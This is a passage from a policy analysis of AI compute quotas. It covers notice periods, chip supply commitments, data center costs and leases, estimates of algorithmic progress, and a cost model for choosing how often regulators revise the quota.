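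If a regulator raises the quota by more than the fabs can supply, the extra allowance may be of little use for three to five years, until new fabs reach their planned output. Announcing a likely increase early is therefore useful, even if the number isn't final.

If an agreement also caps chip production, as MIRI's draft and the pause-button proposal would, the fab owner has to obey the limit directly and can't avoid it by selling the same chips in another country. The production cap would therefore need its own notice period of about four and a half years, long enough to cover an American fab from the start of construction until it reaches planned output.

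## What buyers, lenders and states commit to in advance

About 70 percent of Nvidia's supply orders fall due within 15 months, while the data centers that will hold its chips are leased for 15 to 20 years. After a quota cut, contracts like these determine who pays for capacity that may go unused.

The table lists the main commitments, roughly from shortest to longest, and assumes a cut in a hardware quota. If a use quota were cut instead, the owner could run other work on the chips and would lose less.

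| Commitment | Usual length | Who loses first after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for chips, memory and packaging | 1 to 3 years | the buyer, unless it can cancel |
| Construction loans | until the building opens, sometimes longer | the project's owner, then the bank |
| Subsidies for chip plants | several years | taxpayers, for money already paid |
| Power purchase contracts | often 10 to 20 years | the company that buys the power |
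| Data center leases | 15 to 20 years | the tenant, then any guarantor, then the landlord |
| Power lines and substations | several decades | the data center's owner or other electricity customers |

### Nvidia's supply orders

Nvidia designs chips but buys parts and manufacturing from other companies, so it has to order long before it sells. Its outstanding supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mainly because it signed multiyear contracts for memory.

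The July schedule below comes from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and the October one from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028.

| Payment due | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
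| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Of the October total, $272 billion (70 percent) falls due by January 2028, 15 months after the accounts closed, and 93 percent falls due by January 2029. Nvidia could use nearly all the parts it had on order if it had 27 months' notice of a lower quota, plus a few months to assemble and sell the last systems. A data center builder needs longer, 39 months between its first very large order and opening, so chip supply orders probably don't determine the notice period.

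The schedule can change quickly, though. Between July and October, Nvidia's orders for fiscal 2028 rose from $87 billion to $203 billion. A regulator who used the July accounts to estimate the cost of a cut would have missed more than half of the October total.

Some of the orders in the totals are not final. In its July filing, Nvidia (2026) says it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements until it places firm orders, though this may cost extra. It also warns that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand is lower than expected.

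In April 2025 the US government began to require an export license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for excess H20 stock and parts it had already agreed to buy.

A worldwide quota cut could cost much more. In the earlier example, a 12 percent quota cut reduced a year's chip purchases by 30 percent. If Nvidia had to pay for 30 percent of its fiscal 2028 orders and never used them, it would lose $61 billion, a little less than its net income in the October quarter. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Nvidia buys parts for current and future chip generations and could use some of them later.

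Nvidia also can't yet make as much as its customers want. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026), customers' forecasts in August pointed to demand doubling in the following year. Nvidia now expects to grow by about 75 percent, so demand could come in about 12 percent below those forecasts before Nvidia had parts left over. But Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, reportedly told senior executives in August that he worried about how much Nvidia had agreed to buy while large customers were turning to other chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

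Suppliers protect themselves by asking for money in advance. Rooprai, in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*, reports that customers of the memory maker Micron had committed $32 billion under long-term agreements by September 2026, mostly as cash deposits. Those agreements covered about $150 billion in sales. A customer that backed out of its agreement after a quota cut would presumably lose some of its deposit, and Micron would have to find other buyers for the memory.

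### Leases and guarantees

Large technology companies often sign leases for data centers that haven't been built yet. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet had $662 billion of data center leases that hadn't yet begun. These leases don't appear on the companies' balance sheets, so a regulator who looked only there would underestimate what a quota cut could cost.

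OpenAI's leases at the PORTS campus in Pike County, Ohio, run for 20 years. The developer SB Energy will build 4.25 GW of IT power there in nine phases. It expects the first phase in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, so the lease for that phase would last until about 2048. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments, and in return the campus will use almost only Nvidia hardware. The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

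Who would pay for a quota cut in Ohio depends on whether the affected building is finished. According to ABC Color, each of Nvidia's guarantees there takes effect only when its building is finished and ready for service. Before then, SB Energy and its lenders would carry most of the risk. Afterwards, OpenAI would owe rent for space it could no longer fill, unless the lease let it leave after a change in the law. Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI defaulted, and SB Energy would bear any loss the guarantee didn't cover. By November 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees.

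The guarantees amount to about $25 billion per gigawatt, or $7.4 billion for 30 percent of a gigawatt. That is more than the buildings and their equipment cost, presumably because rent includes financing over 20 years and the guarantees also cover power. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* also lists transmission costs among the items covered.

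A regulator can't sensibly promise to keep a quota fixed until 2048. But OpenAI, the tenant, can adapt several times during the lease, because the chips wear out or become outdated long before the building does. Nvidia expects the Ohio campus to go through several generations of hardware, each worth $150 billion to $200 billion. If the quota falls shortly before the chips are due for replacement, OpenAI can buy fewer new ones, and its main loss would be the rent on the empty space.

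### Loans, power contracts and public money

Banks prefer to lend for a data center when someone creditworthy has promised to pay for its capacity. Nvidia sometimes makes that promise for smaller cloud companies. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia guarantees payment for a minimum share of the capacity and receives part of the rental revenue above that level (Fortune, 2026). The agreements in Nvidia's July accounts could require it to buy up to $36 billion of cloud capacity, some of it after 2031.

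This arrangement shifts the first loss from the bank to Nvidia. If a quota cut left the cloud company with chips it couldn't run, the guaranteed payments might still cover the loan, depending on how the contract treated capacity closed by law. Without a guarantee, the project's owner loses its investment first, and the bank loses only if the remaining value doesn't cover the debt. Lenders who expected frequent cuts would probably ask owners to put in more of their own money, even if no cut came.

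Power contracts are easier to get out of, because other customers also need electricity. A 1 GW campus that pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $1.3 billion a year on power. If a 30 percent quota cut reduced its power use by the same share, it would have about $0.4 billion worth of electricity to resell each year and would lose only the difference between its contract price and the market price.

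Utilities can't move power lines and substations to another customer in the same way. If a utility builds them for a data center that then uses less power than planned, other customers may have to cover the cost through their bills. According to Nvidia (2026), the Ohio campus project is supposed to pay for its own power infrastructure, which leaves the public less exposed to that cost. The developer has also promised an $80 million community fund and tens of thousands of jobs, and local people could lose some of those benefits if the quota is cut.

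Governments also commit money to chip plants early, as the United States did for SK Hynix's plant in Indiana. A government that pays in stages, as the plant reaches milestones, can stop paying if a lower quota makes the plant unnecessary. The company then has to finance the rest itself, and taxpayers lose the money already paid unless the contract lets the government reclaim it.

### How long AI chips stay useful

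A company has to earn back the price of its chips while they are still worth running, and estimates of that period differ by a factor of two. 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本* reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that spreads the cost over six years. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years, because data center chips often last no longer. Kress calls Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", but Nvidia benefits when lenders believe that.

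Part of the disagreement is about whether a chip's life ends when it stops working or when it is no longer worth keeping. According to Bernstein, a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips performs 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations as a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell. An owner with a fixed power supply may therefore replace working chips with better ones.

Bernstein estimates that the racks for a 1 GW Vera Rubin campus cost $32 billion. The table spreads that cost evenly over each lifetime, assuming no resale value.

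| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to earn back each year | $10.7 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Value left after three years | none | $16 billion |
| Loss if the owner must then retire 30 percent | none | $4.8 billion |

The Bernstein estimate puts annual hardware depreciation at $7.9 billion. But that is roughly a sixth of the $47 billion cost of the whole campus, so it seems to include buildings, which last much longer than six years.

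If chips last three years, their owner needs high revenue immediately but would lose little from a later cut. If they last six, the owner can accept lower revenue but will care about the quota for longer. Including the 51 months before opening, the owner would want to know its quota for about seven years in the first case and ten in the second.

Chip lifetimes also limit how fast a regulator can lower a hardware quota without forcing anyone to switch off working chips. If the stock stays the same size and has an even mix of ages, a third of the chips retire each year if they last three years, and a sixth if they last six. But the current stock is growing fast and most of it is new. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 110 percent in the year to October 2026. If purchases double every year, only 14 percent of the stock retires in the following year if chips last three years, and less than 2 percent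 if they last six.

A hardware quota would probably make owners keep chips longer. Once an owner reaches its limit, new chips mainly save electricity because they can't add computing capacity. Electricity costs $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt, so the savings would rarely pay for new racks.

### What a 1 GW campus costs

Published estimates of the cost of a 1 GW AI data center range from $30 billion to $60 billion, and most of the difference comes from the chips. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) describes the lowest estimate, a Bloomberg scenario for Texas. Euro2day's *Berstein* reports the highest, from Nvidia, which gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion. Four of the estimates separate the cost of computing equipment from other costs.

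| Estimate | Chips, servers and network | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, Texas scenario | $17 billion | $13 billion | $30 billion |
| Bernstein, Blackwell generation | about $20 billion | about $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin generation | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |

The split in the second row comes from the percentages in VnExpress' *Trung tâm dữ liệu AI một gigawatt trị giá 35 tỷ USD*. The land, buildings, power and cooling cost $13 billion to $15 billion in all four. Chips cost more per gigawatt with each generation. SiliconANGLE puts Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for Hopper, the H100's generation, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and about $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The newer chips also do more work, so computing capacity hasn't necessarily become more expensive.

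### The loss from a 30 percent cut during construction

The example below uses the $47 billion estimate and the 51-month schedule for a campus with a four-year grid wait. The company starts each step as late as it can without delaying the opening. The split of the $15 billion is an assumption. It roughly matches the Blackwell estimate and a PwC partner's view, in Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?*, that power and cooling make up 55 to 65 percent of a facility's cost.

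The recovery rates are also assumptions. They combine resale proceeds with the company's savings from canceling. In a local cut, only this company's quota falls, so others can buy its equipment. The example halves the recovery rate for equipment in a worldwide cut because many companies try to sell at once.

| Component | Cost | Commitment | Recovered, local cut | Recovered, worldwide cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
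| Land, permits and studies | $0.5 billion | by month 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Transformers and substation | $2.5 billion | month 12 | 60% | 30% |
| Buildings | $5.5 billion | evenly, months 16 to 48 | 20% | 20% |
| Cooling and internal power | $6.5 billion | month 24 | 40% | 20% |
| Chips, servers and network | $32 billion | month 33 | 80% | 40% |

The company orders its chips 15 months before the racks go in. After a 30 percent quota cut, it has no use for 30 percent of everything it has committed to, and it loses whatever it can't recover. In month 18, for instance, 30 percent of the transformers and substation is worth $0.75 billion. If the cut is local, the company recovers 60 percent of that and loses $0.3 billion.

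| Month of the cut | Committed so far | Loss, local cut | Loss, worldwide cut | Largest part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $0.5 billion | under $0.1 billion | under $0.1 billion | land, permits and studies |
| 18 | $3.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion | transformers and substation |
| 32 | $12.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.8 billion | cooling and internal power |
| 36 | $44.9 billion | $4.3 billion | $8.7 billion | chips, servers and network |

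The slow components, transformers and the substation, account for about two thirds of the loss from a local cut in month 18, when the loss is still small, but only 7 percent in month 36. By then chips make up 45 percent of the loss from a local cut and 66 percent of the loss from a worldwide one. The chip order therefore determines how much the company can lose, even though the grid connection determines how early it has to start.

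That result depends partly on the price of the chips. If they cost $17 billion, as in the Bloomberg scenario, the company would lose slightly more on cooling and internal power than on the chips after a local cut, but would still lose the most on the chips after a worldwide cut. The result depends even more on the recovery rate, which nobody has tested in a market where every buyer's quota had just fallen.

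The example probably overstates the loss on buildings, since the company could leave the last ones unbuilt. It may also overstate the loss on land. In the main US markets, land with available power rose 51 percent in value in 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, though a quota cut could reverse some of that. But the example leaves out loan interest, rent and lost profits, which would add to the loss.

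The largest jump comes between months 32 and 36, when the loss from a worldwide cut triples because the company has ordered its chips. If the company knows in advance that the regulator will decide on the quota in month 34, it can wait a month or two and then order the right number. Waiting may delay the opening slightly but would avoid most of the largest loss in the table.

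## How fast a fixed quota goes out of date

Suppose a state's hardware quota stays at two million H100-equivalents for four years. If algorithms keep improving at their historical rate, by the end the state can do work that would have taken 162 million H100-equivalents at the start.

Effective compute puts a number on this. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year:

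effective compute after t years = C × gᵗ

C is the quota in H100-equivalents, and g is the factor by which compute efficiency improves each year. If g is 3, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Faster chips don't affect g, because a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. Better training data does affect g, although most researchers call the whole efficiency gain "algorithmic progress".

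*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that better hardware, more spending and better algorithms combined increase effective compute about tenfold a year. A fixed quota stops the growth from hardware and spending but not from algorithms.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The threefold figure in MIRI's draft agreement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. They let effective size and effective data grow exponentially over time and fitted the result to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g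 about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. This estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and estimated a g of about 6. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), and described each model with this equation:

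capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers measured k within families of models that share a training recipe and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is e raised to 0.297/0.168, or about 6. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and their values of g were 5, 4 and 20. Including the statistical error in each, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

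The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement with three others. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he tracked the smallest amount of training compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of test scores. The median decline was 16-fold a year and his weighted average was about 60-fold, but estimates for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, though he previously believed it was threefold.

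In 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on the two earlier studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is now 10 for all stages of training, though he says it might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | g | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7, usually rounded to 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
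| Ho and colleagues | mostly pretraining, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%), around a guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | all training, judgment from the literature | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

More recent papers haven't settled on a higher number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates from 2.5 to 10 for large models and use 3 in their own calculations. They also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, but it cites a single study from 2024, so it adds little independent support.

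### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. They can do this with little compute by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. As Epoch AI points out, distillation doesn't help anyone surpass the strongest existing model with the same compute. A quota meant to limit the most capable models should therefore use the lower estimates, between about 3 and 10.

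The catch-up rate matters more for the thresholds that decide which small clusters and training runs need monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the rate at 3 to 60. It warns that small, unmonitored clusters could eventually be enough to train dangerous models, at which point limits on compute would stop working.

Some of the gap also comes from what counts as training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute. But these models also need more compute to run. Scher compares models by training compute alone, so his method understates the total compute that reasoning models use. Developers also train newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which exaggerates progress in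 every estimate based on test scores.

In the full analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, some developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a year earlier, with a twentieth of its training compute. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because small choices changed the results so much, but the critic's own forecast was about a thirteenth, still a much faster decline than threefold. Nobody seems to have published a check of either forecast yet.

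A single value of g also leaves out large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Two states with the same quota could therefore have very different amounts of effective compute.

### What happens to the quota over four years

The table shows how much effective compute grows under a fixed quota. Cunningham and colleagues take the 1.5, an estimate for pretraining small models, from work by Gundlach and others.

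| g | Half a year | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 | 13 million |

The bottom row can't be a realistic four-year forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If that requirement fell 60-fold every year, one H100 could train an equivalent model in about 12 minutes four years later. Catch-up rates this high probably reflect a short period in which developers discovered several methods that save compute at once.

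Even at g = 3, a regulator who wants to hold effective compute constant has to cut the quota to 1/81 of its original size over four years. A quota of two million H100-equivalents would fall to about 25,000, which draw about 25 megawatts. That is less than half the power of an average building at New Carlisle when the campus opened.

### Why a longer notice period doesn't solve this

Suppose the regulator announces in January 2027 that the quota will fall by two thirds every year until 2031. Builders have four years' notice of the last cut, which is more than the 39 months they need before their first very large order. With that notice they can avoid ordering chips they can't use, but only by not building.

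A data center that opened under this schedule could never earn back its cost. If its share of the quota fell smoothly by a factor of three each year, its chips could do only as much work in their first three years as they would in ten and a half months at full capacity. Even if the chips lasted forever, the total would stay below 11 months. If the share fell tenfold each year (g = 10), the total would be about five months. The chips need three to six years of revenue to pay for themselves, regardless of the notice period.

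Waiting for old chips to wear out doesn't work either. Even if a third of them retire each year, an owner who buys nothing new still has 67 percent of the original capacity after a year, twice what the quota allows.

A use quota avoids some of this waste, as long as enough customers want the capacity that training no longer uses.

With a long notice period, the regulator also has to forecast g further ahead. If officials set the 2031 quota in 2027 on the assumption that g is 3, and it is actually 6, the quota will allow 16 times as much effective compute as they intended. If g is actually 2, the quota will allow only a fifth as much as they intended. The best revision interval therefore depends on how large an error the regulator can accept.

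### If the aim is only to slow capability growth

A regulator who only wants to slow AI progress can avoid most of these cuts. In the equation above, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each step requires several times as much compute as the last. ChinaTalk uses the same relationship to argue that US companies could give up a large share of their compute and fall behind less than people expect.

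Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 points a year. Under a fixed quota, progress that recently took a year would therefore take about 22 months.

The next table applies their central values to other targets, on the assumption that the compute used for the largest training runs changes in proportion to the quota.

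| Target for capability growth | Yearly change in the quota | Two million H100-equivalents after four years |
|---|---|---|
| recent rate | 4.5-fold increase | about 800 million |
| three quarters of the recent rate | doubling | 31 million |
| half the recent rate | 12% cut | 1.2 million |
| a quarter of the recent rate | 61% cut | 45,000 |
| no growth | 83% cut | 1,700 |

Owners can meet the 12 percent cut in the third row by retiring chips at the normal rate, once their chips are evenly mixed in age. This holds whether chips last three years or six. The 61 percent cut in the fourth row would force owners to switch off working chips. So a regulator can probably halve the rate of progress without stranding many data centers, but can't go much further with a hardware quota alone.

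These numbers depend heavily on k, though. Across the three Llama families, the yearly gain at fixed compute ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so a fixed quota might slow progress to a fifth of its recent rate or barely slow it.

One-time cuts have little effect. At g = 3, the 30 percent cut that cost the company in the earlier example up to $8.7 billion would set effective compute back by about four months, the time better algorithms would take to make up the difference.

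### Whether algorithms would keep improving under a quota

All these projections assume g stays the same after the quota takes effect. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a quota might slow the progress that makes it go out of date.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Two strict caps would each have excluded only about half of these innovations: a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and a limit of eight H100s.

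Some important innovations needed very little compute. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a little over a day of computing on one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, often because they did the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers only had to check the speed. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, twice Barnett's cap of eight chips.

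Barnett probably underestimates how much compute is needed for progress, because he counts only published experiments from successful projects. Failed attempts and later tests on large models could add a lot. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. Barnett works for MIRI and co-wrote its draft, which restricts research as well as compute, and his results support restricting both.

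The compute needed to develop each innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount at which MIRI's draft would prohibit a single training run. A cap might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research, though a national quota of two million H100-equivalents would still leave room for many projects of that size.

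### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues offer a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023.

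Much of the missing gain may come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced at one level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the researchers attributed 88 percent of the gain they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. If they are right, much of the apparently steady progress came from using a few old ideas on larger and larger computers, and a quota that stopped training runs from growing would also stop much of the gain.

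There is little evidence for this at large scale. The experiments went up to only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of the runs in the extrapolation, and they didn't test post-training or better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could keep improving their data under a quota.

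Training runs could also keep growing for a while under a fixed quota. In 2024 about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A company in that position could make its largest run up to ten times bigger by giving up experiments. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that would allow about another year and a half of growth. With fewer experiments, though, the company would probably find fewer new algorithms.

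### If AI speeds up its own research

AI systems that help with research could raise g even under a fixed quota. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or compute. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that this figure is rising.

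That threshold assumes g has been 3. With Epoch AI's guess of 10 and everything else unchanged, the threshold is about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate already exceeds. Both percentages are too uncertain to show that such an acceleration has begun. But a regulator can't assume that a quota will slow algorithmic progress, and needs a revision schedule that still works if g falls to 1.5 or rises to 10.

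## Calculating the revision interval and the notice period

In the simple model below, the best interval between revisions is 6 to 17 months, but a data center builder needs 39 months' notice before its first very large order. The interval depends on how fast the quota becomes wrong and how much a revision costs, while the notice period depends mainly on how long construction takes.

The model is an illustration made for this report and does not come from a published study. Nobody has measured the two costs in it, so the exact results matter less than which inputs change them.

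### The costs to balance

The model assumes that at every moment there is an ideal quota, the one officials would choose if they knew exactly what current algorithms can do with a given number of chips. The actual quota drifts away from this ideal until the next revision. The model measures the error as the natural logarithm of the actual quota divided by the ideal one, so a quota of twice the ideal is as wrong as a quota of half the ideal. The yearly loss is *a* times the square of that error, so small errors cause little loss and large ones cause much more.

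Each revision also costs K, which covers the officials' work, the negotiations between states and the new plans that firms have to make.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| a | yearly loss when the quota is wrong by a factor of 2.7 (a log error of 1) | 1 |
| K | cost of one revision | 0.25 |
| T | revision interval in years | to be calculated |
| N | notice period in years | varies |
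| r | yearly growth of the log error if the quota stays flat, equal to ln g | 1.1 (g = 3) |
| σ | standard deviation of the random error after one year | 0.5 |
| s | standard deviation of the officials' error about r | 0.5 |

With these values, a revision is as bad as three months with a quota that is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Only the ratio of K to a affects the best interval, so neither has to be expressed in money.

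### A flat quota while algorithms improve steadily

Officials set the quota at the ideal level and leave it there for T years. After t years the log error is rt and the loss is running at ar²t² a year. Over the whole interval the loss adds up to ar²T³/3. Adding the cost of one revision and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

K/T + ar²T²/3

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when

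T³ = 3K/(2ar²)

With the values in the table, the best interval T is about 8 months, and by then the quota is too loose by a factor of 2.1. If g is 1.5 instead of 3, the best interval is 16 months, and if g is 10, it is 5 months.

Officials can reduce the average error by making the quota too strict at first. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) studies the same problem for a firm whose ideal price rises with inflation. It finds that the firm should set the price that will be ideal about halfway through the interval, so that its price is a little too high at first and a little too low later. A quota set this way would be 1.8 times too strict at the start of the interval and 1.8 times too loose at the end. For the same interval, the average squared error is a quarter of what it would be if the quota started at the right level. The formula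 becomes T³ = 6K/(ar²), which gives an interval of about 13 months.

### A forward schedule with random errors

Since officials expect algorithms to improve, they can publish a forward schedule in which the quota already follows the expected trend. Only the unpredictable part of progress then causes errors. Suppose these errors accumulate at random, so that their variance is σ²t after t years and averages σ²T/2 over the interval. The yearly cost is K/T + aσ²T/2, which is smallest when

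T² = 2K/(aσ²)

At σ = 0.5 the interval is about 17 months. Alvarez and colleagues derive the same square-root rule for a firm that can set a path for its price instead of a single number.

They also find that a firm shouldn't plan price increases in advance when inflation is low, because each change costs money. Algorithms improve much faster than prices rise, so scheduling quota changes in advance is worthwhile here. If progress has both a steady trend and random errors, the lowest loss from a flat quota is 0.47 a year, with a revision every 11 months, even if officials set it half an interval ahead. A schedule lowers the loss to 0.35 a year.

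Notice makes the information behind the quota older. A quota decided with N years' notice applies from N to N + T years after the decision, so the average variance rises to σ²(N + T/2). The yearly cost is now

K/T + aσ²T/2 + aσ²N

The last term doesn't contain T, so the best interval stays at 17 months however long the notice is. Longer notice still increases the loss. With 39 months' notice, the last term is 0.81, more than twice the loss from revisions and random errors without notice. Most of this extra loss applies to hardware quotas, because use quotas need much less notice.

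### When officials are unsure how fast algorithms improve

The estimates of g differ so widely that officials are likely to get the trend itself wrong. Suppose that each time they decide, their estimate of r is off by an amount with standard deviation s, and that the error lasts until the quota they set expires. After t years the variance is s²t². Averaged over the period when the quota applies, the yearly cost is

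K/T + as²(N² + NT + T²/3)

The best interval now depends on the notice period:

K/T² = as²(N + 2T/3)

At s = 0.5, the revision interval T is about 14 months with no notice and 6.5 months with three years' notice. The expected loss grows with the square of the forecast's age, so keeping a quota for another month does more harm when the forecast behind it is three years old than when it is new.

The next table shows the best interval for other values of s. The published range for pretraining progress from 2012 to 2023 corresponds to an s of about 0.3, and Epoch AI's wider guess for all stages of training corresponds to an s of about 1.25.

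| s | No notice | One year's notice | Three years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.25 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |

Bank regulators combine long notice with frequent decisions when they set the countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that banks must hold when lending grows dangerously fast. In *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tells national authorities to announce increases up to 12 months ahead and to make decisions about the buffer at least quarterly. It recommends this frequency partly because, with such long notice, less frequent decisions might mean the buffer isn't ready when the credit cycle turns.

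The Croatian National Bank's *Countercyclical capital buffer* shows this in practice. In December 2025 the central bank decided to raise the buffer to 2 percent from January 2027, and in September 2026 to raise it again, to 2.25 percent from October 2027. In the last three months of 2026, Croatian banks therefore knew two future levels and when each would take effect.

### How much the exact interval matters

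A regulator who misses the best revision interval by a moderate amount loses little. Under a forward schedule with random errors, revising twice or half as often as is best raises the yearly cost by 25 percent with no notice period and by less than 8 percent with 39 months' notice. When the trend is uncertain and the notice period is three years, annual revisions cost about 6 percent more than revisions every 6.5 months.

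The best interval also grows less than proportionally with K, the unmeasured cost of a revision. If the true cost is ten times the assumed one, the best interval is 3.2 times as long under the square-root rule and 2.2 times as long under the cube-root rule.

Officials can also check the quota more often than they change it. Alvarez and colleagues separate the cost of checking whether a price is still right from the cost of changing it. In the surveys they cite, the median firm in the euro area reviews its prices a little under three times a year but changes them only about once. Measuring algorithmic progress probably takes much less work than renegotiating a quota between governments, so the same pattern would make sense for quotas.

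Suppose that checking is free, a change costs 0.25 and the quota follows a forward schedule with no notice. By Alvarez and colleagues' approximation, officials should leave the schedule alone until the quota is wrong by a factor of about 2.2, which would happen every 29 months on average. The Croatian central bank assesses its buffer every quarter but lists only six decisions since 2015.

### Whether long lead times justify long intervals

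In these formulas, lead time affects only the notice period. If a data center takes four years to build, that is a reason to give long notice of a quota change, but not to wait four years between decisions.

Britain's Capacity Market follows this logic. Through it, the government pays power stations and other suppliers to be available when electricity is short. The government holds the main auction four years before delivery to leave time to build new plants, according to the Low Carbon Contracts Company's *The role of auctions in the Capacity Market*. Even so, it holds a main auction every year, along with a smaller one that buys capacity a year ahead and adjusts the volume to newer forecasts, as Energy UK (2026), the industry's trade association, explains.

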